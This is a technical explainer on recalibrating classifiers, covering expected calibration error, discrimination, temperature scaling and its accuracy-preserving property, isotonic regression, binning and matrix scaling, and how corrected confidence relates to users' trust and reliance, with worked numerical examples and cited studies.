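# Recalibrating a classifier: effects on its accuracy and on its users' trust

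## What recalibration changes, and what accuracy and trust mean

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers also give each class a probability. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence in the prediction. Recalibration adjusts these probabilities after training and is meant to make them match how often the classifier is right. If predictions with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, recalibration should lower the 90% to about 70%.

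Recalibrating a classifier does not necessarily make it more accurate or make people trust it more. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class is the true one. Some recalibration methods cannot change any predicted class, while others can change many, which may raise or lower accuracy. Recalibration often lowers the confidence the classifier reports, and only experiments can show how people respond to the corrected number.

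### Calibration and its measurement

The standard illustration is a weather forecast. Suppose a meteorologist puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. Nobody can tell from tomorrow's weather whether 70% was the right figure for that day. But, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, one can collect all the days on which she said 70% and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. She is calibrated if the forecast and the observed frequency roughly match for every number she uses. She is overconfident if it rains on only 70% of her "90%" days, and underconfident if her numbers are lower than the observed frequencies.

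For a classifier the condition concerns the predicted class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No real classifier meets this exactly, and nobody could confirm it from a finite sample anyway, since few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of right predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

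$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a classifier makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and seven are right, all ten fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.2. If it makes ten more with 60% confidence and six are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in their bin is zero. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE of all twenty is 0.1.

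Ten predictions are weak evidence about calibration. At a confidence of 90%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on estimating the uncertainty of language models and found that 16 used ECE, many on fewer than 5,000 test examples. At that size, replacing the bins with a smoothed estimate can change which model appears better calibrated.

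A classifier can also have a low ECE when its confidence is badly wrong for particular classes. Gupta and Ramdas construct a case with two equally common kinds of patient. The classifier predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, always with 60% confidence. Its predictions of disease 1 are right only 20% of the time, and its predictions of disease 2 are always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, even though the confidence is 40 percentage points too high for one kind of patient and 40 too low for the other. The example is artificial, but Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in an ordinary image classifier. Among predictions with a confidence between 50% and 60%, overall accuracy matched confidence almost exactly, but predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%. They propose checking calibration separately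 for each predicted class, which makes sense if the concern is what a user should believe, because a user sees the class along with the confidence.

### What the correction does

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, describes the general procedure. The trained classifier $f$ stays frozen. A practitioner runs $f$ on a calibration set, which is labelled data not used in training, and fits a function $g$ that turns $f$'s probabilities into better ones. The system then outputs $g(f(x))$ instead of $f(x)$.

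The data have to be new to the classifier because its confidence on its own training examples is a poor guide. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. During this phase, the error of one of their networks on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. So a more accurate classifier may well be more overconfident.

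In the example of the ten predictions, the simplest $g$ replaces 0.9 with 0.7. If later data follow the same pattern as the calibration set, the ECE drops to zero. The predictions themselves don't change, so the same seven are still right.

$g$ also cannot tell those ten cases apart. It receives only the probabilities from $f$, not the email or the photograph, so two inputs with identical probabilities get identical corrections. This limits what any recalibration can achieve, and the limit involves a property of forecasts that calibration does not measure.

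### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones or, with two classes, how well the probability of rain separates wet days from dry ones. It doesn't depend on the absolute level of the numbers. If it rains on thirty of a hundred days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows how often it rains. A second forecaster gives 40% on every day that turns out rainy and 10% on every day that turns out dry. His numbers are wrong, but his discrimination is perfect because he gives every wet day a higher probability than every dry one.

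If a forecast counts as "rain" when the probability exceeds 50% (the usual decision threshold), both forecasters predict dry weather every day and are right 70% of the time. A function that turns 40% into 100% and 10% into 0% makes the second forecaster right every day. Recalibration can't make the first forecaster more accurate, because any $g$ must give all hundred days the same number.

The table adds a variant of the second forecaster that gives a 60% chance of rain on wet days and 40% on dry ones. It also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Lower scores are better.

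| Forecaster | Wet days | Dry days | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Perfect ranking, both numbers below half | 40% | 10% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| Perfect ranking, numbers either side of half | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Either ranking forecaster after recalibration | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster with the worst ECE is right every day. The same correction raises accuracy from 70% to 100% in one case but doesn't change it in the other, because the predicted probabilities in that case were already on the correct side of the threshold.

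If ECE were the only measure, the best way to recalibrate any classifier would be to replace all its predictions with the base rate. Berta and colleagues make this point to explain why they rank methods by the improvement in Brier score. They also cite a general result that $g$ can preserve but never improve what they call refinement, the part of a forecast's quality that comes from telling cases apart. The table is consistent with this result because the second forecaster's numbers already contained all the information about which days were wet, and the 50% threshold was in the wrong place for them.

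### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing what people do. The two don't always occur together. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust". For example, an employee may not trust a system that her job requires her to use.

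Neither shows whether the person was right to follow the advice. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In the earlier example, seven of the ten predictions at 90% were right, so a user who follows all ten over-relies three times, and a user who ignores all ten under-relies seven times. To do better than either, a user has to pick out the three errors. The confidence doesn't help with that, before or after recalibration, because it is the same for all ten.

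The corrected number can help people weigh the classifier's answer against their own knowledge. Someone who is 80% sure of a different answer, based on independent evidence, has reason to accept the classifier's answer if it is right 90% of the time, but to keep their own if it is right only 70% of the time. If the display shows 90% when the true figure is 70%, they will accept the classifier's answer when they should have kept their own.

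This is why more trust is not in itself a success. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as trust that matches what the system can do. The literature calls this "trust calibration", but the term refers to the user's attitude, not the classifier's probabilities. When recalibration lowers an overconfident classifier's stated confidence from 90% to 70%, a user who pays attention should probably trust it less. If a study finds lower trust after such a correction, that may be the desired result, and a rise in trust may be a problem.

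In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the experimental literature, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. Agreement with the system does not show it either, because a person who agrees may have held the same opinion all along. Most of the 22 studies in their review therefore had participants answer, see the advice, and then choose whether to revise, which shows whether the advice changed their answers and in which direction.

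A further weakness of questionnaires is that some of what studies report as trust may be little more than a guess at accuracy. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to each rate 15 predictions about skin lesions for their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The participants had great difficulty distinguishing the three.

### The two questions

A recalibration method is accuracy-preserving if, whatever the data, the most probable class under $g(f(x))$ is the same as under $f(x)$ for every input. Temperature scaling has this property because it divides all of a network's raw scores by one positive number. Isotonic regression and binning, which replace the probabilities with a step function, do not. Guo and colleagues allowed for both possibilities when they defined the problem for many classes as producing a calibrated confidence and a possibly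 new class.

When recalibration changes a predicted class, it can turn a wrong prediction into a right one, a right one into a wrong one, or, with more than two classes, one wrong prediction into another. Accuracy changes by the number of predictions that became right minus the number that became wrong, divided by the total number of inputs. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when some predictions change.

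The trust question is whether people who see the corrected confidence score believe something different, report a different level of trust, or act differently from people who see the old one. The classifier, the inputs and the predicted classes must be the same for both groups. If $g$ also changes some of the predictions, the groups receive different advice, and any difference in their behaviour could come from that. Whatever $g$ is used, correcting an overconfident classifier makes its scores lower as well as better, so people might follow it less merely because the scores are lower.

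Papers on calibration rarely test how it affects users' trust. Guo and colleagues wanted calibrated confidence partly for users' sake, arguing that people have a natural intuition for probabilities and that good estimates help to establish trustworthiness, but they measured expected calibration error (ECE), not trust. Eight years later, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that little was known about how people react to a calibrated model compared with the original one. The survey by Devic and colleagues is more telling, because it covers only methods whose stated purpose is to help users make decisions, and almost none of those papers included a study with users.

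Cost is surely a large part of the explanation. Berta and colleagues could compare dozens of methods across nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset because they needed only stored predictions, a 1.71-gigabyte download. An experiment on people needs new participants for every variant. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying tools that damage trust costs more in the long run. They support this with a single case, a hospital sepsis-detection system that clinicians came to avoid, and do not estimate the long-run cost.

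In a user study reported in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with help from a language model. Each of the model's answers came with a confidence score from either a calibrated or an uncalibrated method. Participants relied on the model more when a score was high compared with the others. The paper calls this result preliminary and leaves the effect of calibration itself to later work. If people generally read confidence this way, a correction that lowers every score but keeps their order might not change how much people rely on the model.

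## Temperature scaling: a correction that cannot change accuracy

It is easy to build a correction that lowers every score without changing any answer. Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, does it with a single number. A neural network first gives each class a raw score, its logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before that last step:

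$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over all classes. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose an image gets the logits 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at $T = 2$ they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together and lowers the confidence, which is what overconfident networks usually need. A temperature below 1 does the opposite.

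Guo and colleagues brought the method into wide use in 2017. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether forecasts were calibrated. The temperature setting in chatbots uses the same formula, but it changes what a chatbot writes because the chatbot usually draws its next word at random from the probabilities. A classifier always picks the most probable class, and temperature scaling doesn't change which class that is.

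### Fitting the temperature

The practitioner chooses $T$ on the calibration set by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This loss is especially high for confident mistakes. It is 0.69 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when it gives 1%. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one wrong prediction, so almost any optimiser will find it. If the set contains no errors, as can easily happen when it is small, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted classifier becomes 100% confident about everything. The correction then makes overconfidence worse. They mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy.

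In the previous section's example, seven of the ten predictions at 90% confidence were right, as were six of the ten at 60%. If there are only two classes, the best temperature is about 2.4. It lowers the 90% confidence to 71%, close to that group's actual accuracy of 70%, but it also lowers the 60%, which was already correct, to 54%. The ECE falls from 0.1 to about 0.035 and can't reach zero because the same temperature applies to both groups. Thirteen of the twenty predictions are right both before and after scaling.

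### Why the predicted class stays the same

If class $a$ has a higher logit than class $b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$, since $T$ is positive. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{z_a/T} > e^{z_b/T}$. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so $a$ is still more probable than $b$. This holds for every pair of classes, so their order stays the same, and so does the predicted class. This is true however badly $T$ was fitted and whatever data the classifier is later used on. The method is also attractive for experiments on users because it changes the confidence without changing the advice.

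The guarantee assumes that the classifier predicts the most probable class. With two classes, that means a decision threshold of 50%, the only probability that temperature scaling doesn't change. If a clinic flags every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 30%, a patient at 25% rises to 37% at $T = 2$ and is now flagged. To keep its decisions the same, the clinic would have to rescale its threshold in the same way as the probabilities.

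Because temperature scaling leaves 50% fixed, it also can't correct a threshold in the wrong place. For the earlier forecaster who gave 40% on every wet day and 10% on every dry one, the best temperature is about 0.75. It lowers the 40% to 37% and the 10% to 5%. Both are still below 50%, so his accuracy stays at 70%.

### The only linear method with this property

A natural generalisation multiplies the vector of logits $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, so that each class can have its own correction. This is matrix scaling, which can change predictions. Mattei and Loureiro asked which choices of $W$ and $b$ never change the top class, whatever the logits. They proved that these must have the form

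$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^{\top}, \qquad b = \gamma \mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\alpha$ is any vector and $\gamma$ any number. The new logit of class $k$ is then $\beta z_k$ plus an amount, $\alpha^{\top} z + \gamma$, that is the same for every class. Adding the same amount to all logits has no effect on the softmax, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. All that remains is $\beta z_k$, which is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$.

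Other corrections can change the prediction. For example, adding 0.5 to the second class's logit alone does so whenever the first class leads the second by less than 0.5. Because the theorem covers all possible logits, a particular matrix may well leave every prediction in a particular test set unchanged, but this can't be guaranteed in advance. Mattei and Loureiro conclude that people should prefer temperature scaling to matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers, and that anyone who wants more flexibility with the same guarantee has to use a nonlinear correction.

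### More flexible methods that keep the predictions

Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, describe two more flexible corrections that also preserve accuracy. The first gives each input its own temperature, which a small network computes from the input's logits. All logits of one input still share a divisor, so the proof above still applies. The second applies a single increasing function $f$ to every logit. Temperature scaling keeps the gaps between logits in proportion, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 remain equally spaced at any temperature. A curved $f$ can shrink one gap more than the other, and it preserves the order of the classes as long as it is increasing.

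It is hard to guarantee that a neural network will learn an increasing function. Earlier order-preserving maps guaranteed this through their architecture. The network output the slope of $f$, which could only be positive, and the program recovered $f$ by numerical integration, which is slow. Zhao and colleagues instead use an ordinary network for $f$ and train a second network to invert it. A continuous function with an inverse must be either increasing or decreasing throughout, and a decreasing one would reverse the class order and fit the calibration data badly. But the training only encourages invertibility, and only at a finite set of points, so the method isn't strictly accuracy-preserving. Zhao and colleagues call this approach a heuristic and report that accuracy stayed the same in every setting they tried, so it may be close enough in practice.

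The table gives their ECE results, in percent, on three standard image collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Each method had 5,000 calibration images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.09 | 11.88 | 12.83 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.69 | 4.67 | 2.77 |
| A temperature for each input | 0.69 | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Order-preserving network | 0.66 | 2.48 | 0.56 |
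| Invertible logit transformation | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.39 |

By fitting a single number, temperature scaling removes more than three quarters of the calibration error on ImageNet and less than half of it on CIFAR-10. The comparison somewhat favours the flexible methods, because Zhao and colleagues chose the settings of every tunable method by its ECE, and temperature scaling has no such settings. The new method and the older order-preserving network have the same cross-entropy to two decimals on all three datasets, and both beat temperature scaling (0.67 against 0.75 on ImageNet). The gain from a curved $f$ therefore looks real, but the new method's lead over the older network is less certain.

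### A limit on accuracy-preserving methods

However flexible it is, a method that never changes an answer has to leave the wrong answers in place. Ma and Blaschko (2021), in *Meta-Cal*, turned this into a lower bound on calibration error. For a classifier with $k$ classes and accuracy $a$, the bound is

$$\frac{1 - a}{k}.$$

The largest of $k$ probabilities that add up to 1 can't be smaller than $1/k$. So even a method with access to the true labels would have to report a confidence of at least $1/k$ for each wrong prediction. Since a share $1 - a$ of the predictions is wrong, these confidences contribute at least $(1 - a)/k$ to the average over all predictions. With two classes and 70% accuracy, this bound is 0.15. With 1,000 classes and 77% accuracy, it is about 0.0002, which is too small to notice.

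The bound is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it applies to the worst possible grouping of the predictions, such as one that puts all the errors in their own group. Ordinary ECE groups predictions by confidence and can be lower. In Ma and Blaschko's results, the bound for a ten-class network with 92.4% accuracy is 0.0076, but temperature scaling reduced the measured ECE to 0.0051. In the earlier example, correcting ten predictions from 90% to 70% gives an ECE of zero, although the formula gives 0.15 for two classes. An accuracy-preserving method can therefore be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, which doesn't require reducing the confidence of its errors to zero, something the method can't do.

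Ma and Blaschko's own method sacrifices some correct predictions to lower the calibration error. It finds the inputs on which the classifier's probabilities are most spread out and gives all classes equal probability there, so the predicted class is random. It applies temperature scaling to the remaining inputs. On one ImageNet network with 77% accuracy, this lowered the ECE from 0.021 to 0.014. The network lost about 5% of its correct predictions, or nearly four percentage points of accuracy, a loss they set in advance. They have in mind systems in which a person takes over the doubtful cases, where this loss matters less.

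### What can still change: the order of the inputs

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each input. With two classes, it also keeps the order of the inputs from most to least confident, but with more classes that order can change. In the two-class case the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits, so an input with a larger gap has higher confidence at every temperature.

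With three or more classes, the confidence depends on all the gaps. Suppose one input has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so $T = 0.5$ squares them. The first input starts with the higher confidence, but its confidence rises only to 0.51 while the second's rises to 0.63. Squaring barely separates the first input's top two classes because their probabilities are almost equal. It has more effect on the second input, where both other classes are much less probable than the top one.

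Overconfident networks need temperatures above 1, which can also change how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which one input has higher confidence than another at $T = 1$ (0.58 to 0.51) but lower confidence at $T = 3$ (0.41 to 0.43). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class case in which three images rank in a different order at each of $T = 0.3$, 1 and 3. Temperature scaling can therefore improve or worsen discrimination without changing accuracy.

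### Abstaining and referring cases

Discrimination matters most when a system answers only if it is confident and passes the other cases to a person. If the operator sets a fixed cut-off, say 80%, temperature scaling may lower scores of 90% to 70%, so cases that the system used to decide alone now go to a person. The workload rises, and the cut-off comes closer to meaning what the operator thought it meant. Most studies remove this effect by fixing the share of cases the system keeps and measuring how many of those it gets right, so the result depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

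On that measure, recent studies find that temperature scaling makes almost no difference. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found that a single temperature cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Keeping the more confident half of the cases lowered the error rate by 0.074 to 0.135, depending on the model, compared with keeping a random half, and temperature scaling did not change this gain. The paper argues that it could not, because it leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. The order is always preserved with two classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe", but can change with more.

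*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the same for systems that classify every pixel of an image and defer the doubtful ones. In one configuration, temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043, while a score for how well the system's uncertainty identified its errors stayed at 0.722. This evidence is weaker because the calibration was already good, but it shows that fitting a temperature by cross-entropy does not always lower the ECE.

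Rabanser and Papernot ran the broadest test of the many-class case, measuring how far each classifier fell short of an ideal one that ranks all its right predictions above all its wrong ones. For three network designs on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left this shortfall largely unchanged. They found the same on two other image datasets and with Gemma 3, a Google language model, on multiple-choice questions. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall because the average ranks the inputs differently.

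Rabanser and Papernot also argue that reordering must be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't seem to follow, since two inputs swap places if their confidences cross anywhere between $T = 1$ and the fitted temperature, a much looser condition than crossing exactly at the fitted one. They did not count how often this happens, but their measurements are stronger evidence than the argument, and show that any swaps did little good or harm overall.

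Earlier papers disagree less about temperature scaling than they seem to. Rabanser and Papernot cite two 2023 papers that found small improvements from it. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) reported that popular calibration methods often make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. But the large losses there, of 3.8 and 9.1 points on a standard measure of discrimination, came from mixup and label smoothing, which alter how the network is trained. Its only conclusion about temperature scaling is that the method "can hardly improve failure prediction", and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) repeats this finding.

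Making a frozen classifier better at abstaining takes more than a single temperature shared by all inputs. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divided each input's logits by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence. This doesn't change the predicted class, and they report considerable gains for many classifiers. The resulting score can rank cases but can't be read as a probability. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, use information beyond the classifier's probabilities by comparing each input with similar ones in the calibration set. Their method deliberately lowers the confidence of predictions that look doubtful, without changing the class. They report fewer confident errors than with isotonic regression or with focal loss, a training method.

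## Isotonic regression, binning and matrix scaling: corrections that can change accuracy

Most other recalibration methods can change which class a classifier predicts. With enough labelled data to learn how often each score is right, such a method will correct more predictions than it makes wrong, but with too little data it can lower accuracy. In the largest benchmark, the average effect on accuracy in two-class problems is below one percentage point in either direction. With more classes, it ranges from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of more than 70.

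### Corrections for two classes

With two classes, each probability determines the other, so a method only has to correct the probability of the positive class, such as "spam" or "disease". The classifier predicts the positive class when this probability, called the score, is above 50%.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. John Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose raw outputs aren't probabilities, but it works for any two-class classifier. The version for probabilities first converts the score $p$ into log odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero at 50%, and then computes

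$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}.$$

The practitioner chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy on the calibration set. If $b$ is zero, the result is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. The offset $b$ can change predictions. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.61$, a score of 45% becomes 60%, and the classifier predicts the positive class for every original score above about 35%. As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling never reverses the order of two cases and only moves the threshold at which the prediction switches.

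Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. It fits the step function with this property that has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with their outcomes, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the values never fall.

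| Score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| After binning, two cases per bin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this small calibration set, the negative case at 0.60 breaks the increasing order that isotonic regression requires. Averaging its outcome with that of the case at 0.45 gives 0.5, which is still lower than the outcome of 1 at 0.40, so all three cases get their average, 0.67. This moves the cases at 0.40 and 0.45 above the threshold and raises the number of correct predictions from three to five. The gain is weak evidence of better accuracy on new data, because the algorithm was fitted to these six outcomes.

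Isotonic regression also creates ties, such as when scores of 0.40 and 0.60 get the same probability. Ties don't affect two-class predictions unless the shared value is exactly 50%, but they lose part of the ranking. A variant called centred isotonic regression avoids most ties by joining the middles of the steps with straight lines.

Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. The bins can have equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, or hold equal numbers of cases. The values don't have to rise from bin to bin. In the table, the middle bin gets 1 and the top bin gets 0.5. Because 0.5 is the threshold, the predictions for the top bin depend on how the software treats ties.

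### Corrections for more classes

All three methods correct a single number. To use them with more than two classes, practitioners usually take the one-against-the-rest approach, fitting a separate correction for each class to estimate the chance that it is the true one. The corrected numbers generally don't add up to 1, so the program divides each by their sum.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. In the calibration set, the first class was the true one in only 30% of the cases where it got about 40%, the second in 42% of the cases where it got about 35%, and the third in 20% of the cases where it got about 25%. Replacing each probability with the observed frequency switches the prediction from the first class to the second. Since the corrected probabilities add up to 92%, the program rescales them to about 33%, 46% and 22%.

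The division can't change the predicted class, because it scales every class by the same factor. The predicted class switched because each class had a different correction. But the division disturbs the calibration, since the second class ends up with 46% when the data supported 42%. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists this among ten common limitations of existing methods.

Vector and matrix scaling correct all classes together. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the logit $z_k$ becomes $a_k z_k + b_k$. As in the previous section's example, an offset can change the prediction when the leading class is only slightly ahead, which helps if the classifier predicts that class too often. Matrix scaling also lets the corrected logit for "cat" depend on the logit for "dog". With $K$ classes, vector scaling has $2K$ parameters. Matrix scaling has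 $K(K+1)$, or 110 for ten classes, 10,100 for 100 and about a million for 1,000.

### The gain from a perfect correction

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a two-class classifier can gain from recalibration. Let the true rate $c(p)$ be the share of positives among all cases with score $p$. A perfect correction replaces $p$ with $c(p)$.

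If the classifier predicts the positive class for these cases, it is right for a share $c(p)$ of them. If it predicts the negative class, it is right for a share $1 - c(p)$. When $p$ and $c(p)$ lie on the same side of 50%, the correction doesn't change the prediction. When they lie on opposite sides, the prediction switches from the less common class to the more common one, and the share of right predictions rises by the difference between the two, $|2c(p) - 1|$. The gain in accuracy is the average of this difference over all cases, with zero for every case whose prediction stays the same:

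$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,|2c(p) - 1| \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl\{p \text{ and } c(p) \text{ on opposite sides of } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases have a score of 45%, but 60% of them are positive. Before the correction, the classifier predicts the negative class for all 200 and gets 80 right. Afterwards, it predicts the positive class and gets 120 right. If no other prediction changes, accuracy rises by 40 cases in 1,000, or four percentage points. The formula gives the same answer, $0.2 \times |1.2 - 1| = 0.04$.

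The general formula can weight the two kinds of mistake differently. The best threshold $t^*$ then moves away from 50%, and the gain from each switched case is proportional to $|c(p) - t^*|$. If missing a positive case is four times as bad as a false alarm, $t^*$ is 20%.

None of the terms in the average can be negative, so a perfect correction of a two-class score never lowers accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that no rule based on the score alone can do better.

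The formula shows why ECE is a poor guide to the gain in accuracy. Cases with a score of 90% and a true rate of 70% add a lot to the ECE, but correcting their scores changes no predictions because both values are above 50%. Correcting a score of 49% to a true rate of 55% changes every prediction in that group, even though the group adds much less to the ECE.

With more classes, the guarantee holds only if the correction uses all of a case's probabilities together. Correcting each class separately against the rest can lower accuracy even when each correction is perfect. For example, a classifier might handle two equally common kinds of image. It gives kind A probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the true frequencies are 55%, 45% and 0%. It gives kind B 50%, 10% and 40%, while the true frequencies are 34%, 33% and 33%. Because both kinds have a first-class probability of 50%, the correction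 replaces it in both with the average true frequency, 44.5%. For kind A, the second class now has the highest probability, at 45%, so accuracy on that kind falls from 55% to 45%. The prediction for kind B doesn't change, so overall accuracy drops by five points.

### Moving the threshold instead

If a higher score always goes with a higher true rate, a simpler way to get the same predictions is to leave the scores alone and move the threshold to the score at which the true rate reaches 50%. In the 1,000-case example, a threshold just below 45% would produce the same 40 additional right predictions. This doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because the practitioner still has to estimate the true rates to place the threshold. Anyone who sees the score will also still see the wrong number, in this case a 45% chance of disease next to a prediction of disease.

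A single threshold may not give the best predictions if the share of positive cases both rises and falls as the score increases. Suppose cases with scores of 30%, 45% and 70% are positive 60%, 40% and 80% of the time. The best predictions are positive, negative and positive, which no single threshold can produce. Binning can produce them, but isotonic regression can't, because it never lets the probability fall as the score rises.

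Such a curve can arise even in a textbook case, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. In their example, the features of each class follow a normal distribution and the classifier is a logistic regression. If the two distributions have different variances, the true log odds are a quadratic function of the classifier's log odds, so the curve changes direction once. The turning point may lie so far out that hardly any cases reach it.

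### How estimation errors lower accuracy

The calibration set provides only an estimate of $c(p)$, which can fall on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose cases with a score of 55% are positive 60% of the time, so the classifier is predicting the better class. If the calibration set contains 20 such cases, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half are positive. Binning would then switch the prediction, and accuracy on these cases would fall from 60% to 40%. With 200 such cases, the chance of this error is only about 0.2%.

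If the true rate is 90%, an estimate from even 20 cases will almost never fall below 50%. Estimation errors that change the prediction are therefore most likely when the true rate is close to 50%, where they reduce accuracy least. The gains are usually small for a similar reason, since a score is also most likely to be on the wrong side of 50% when the true rate is close to 50%. This probably explains much of why average accuracy changes so little in the benchmarks.

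Methods differ in how they limit the error. Platt scaling fits only two numbers to the entire calibration set, so a few unusual cases have little effect, but if its curve has the wrong shape, more data won't fix that. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but needs more data. Restricting a flexible method can help, as Berta and colleagues showed in *CalArena* when they recalibrated two-class models with CatBoost, a general-purpose learner built from decision trees. Its results improved when they made the trees shallower or forced the corrected probability to rise with the original score, and improved most when they did both.

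### Different cases with the same score

Even a perfect correction treats all cases with the same score alike. In the example, 200 cases had a score of 45% and a true rate of 60%. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half a 30% chance. The corrected classifier predicts the positive class for all of them and gets 120 right. A classifier that could tell the two halves apart would predict the negative class for the second half and get 90 + 70 = 160 right.

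Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of the true chances among cases with the same score the grouping loss, and define it as their variance:

$$\mathrm{GL}(p) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl[\,\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid X) \,\big|\, f(X) = p\,\bigr]$$

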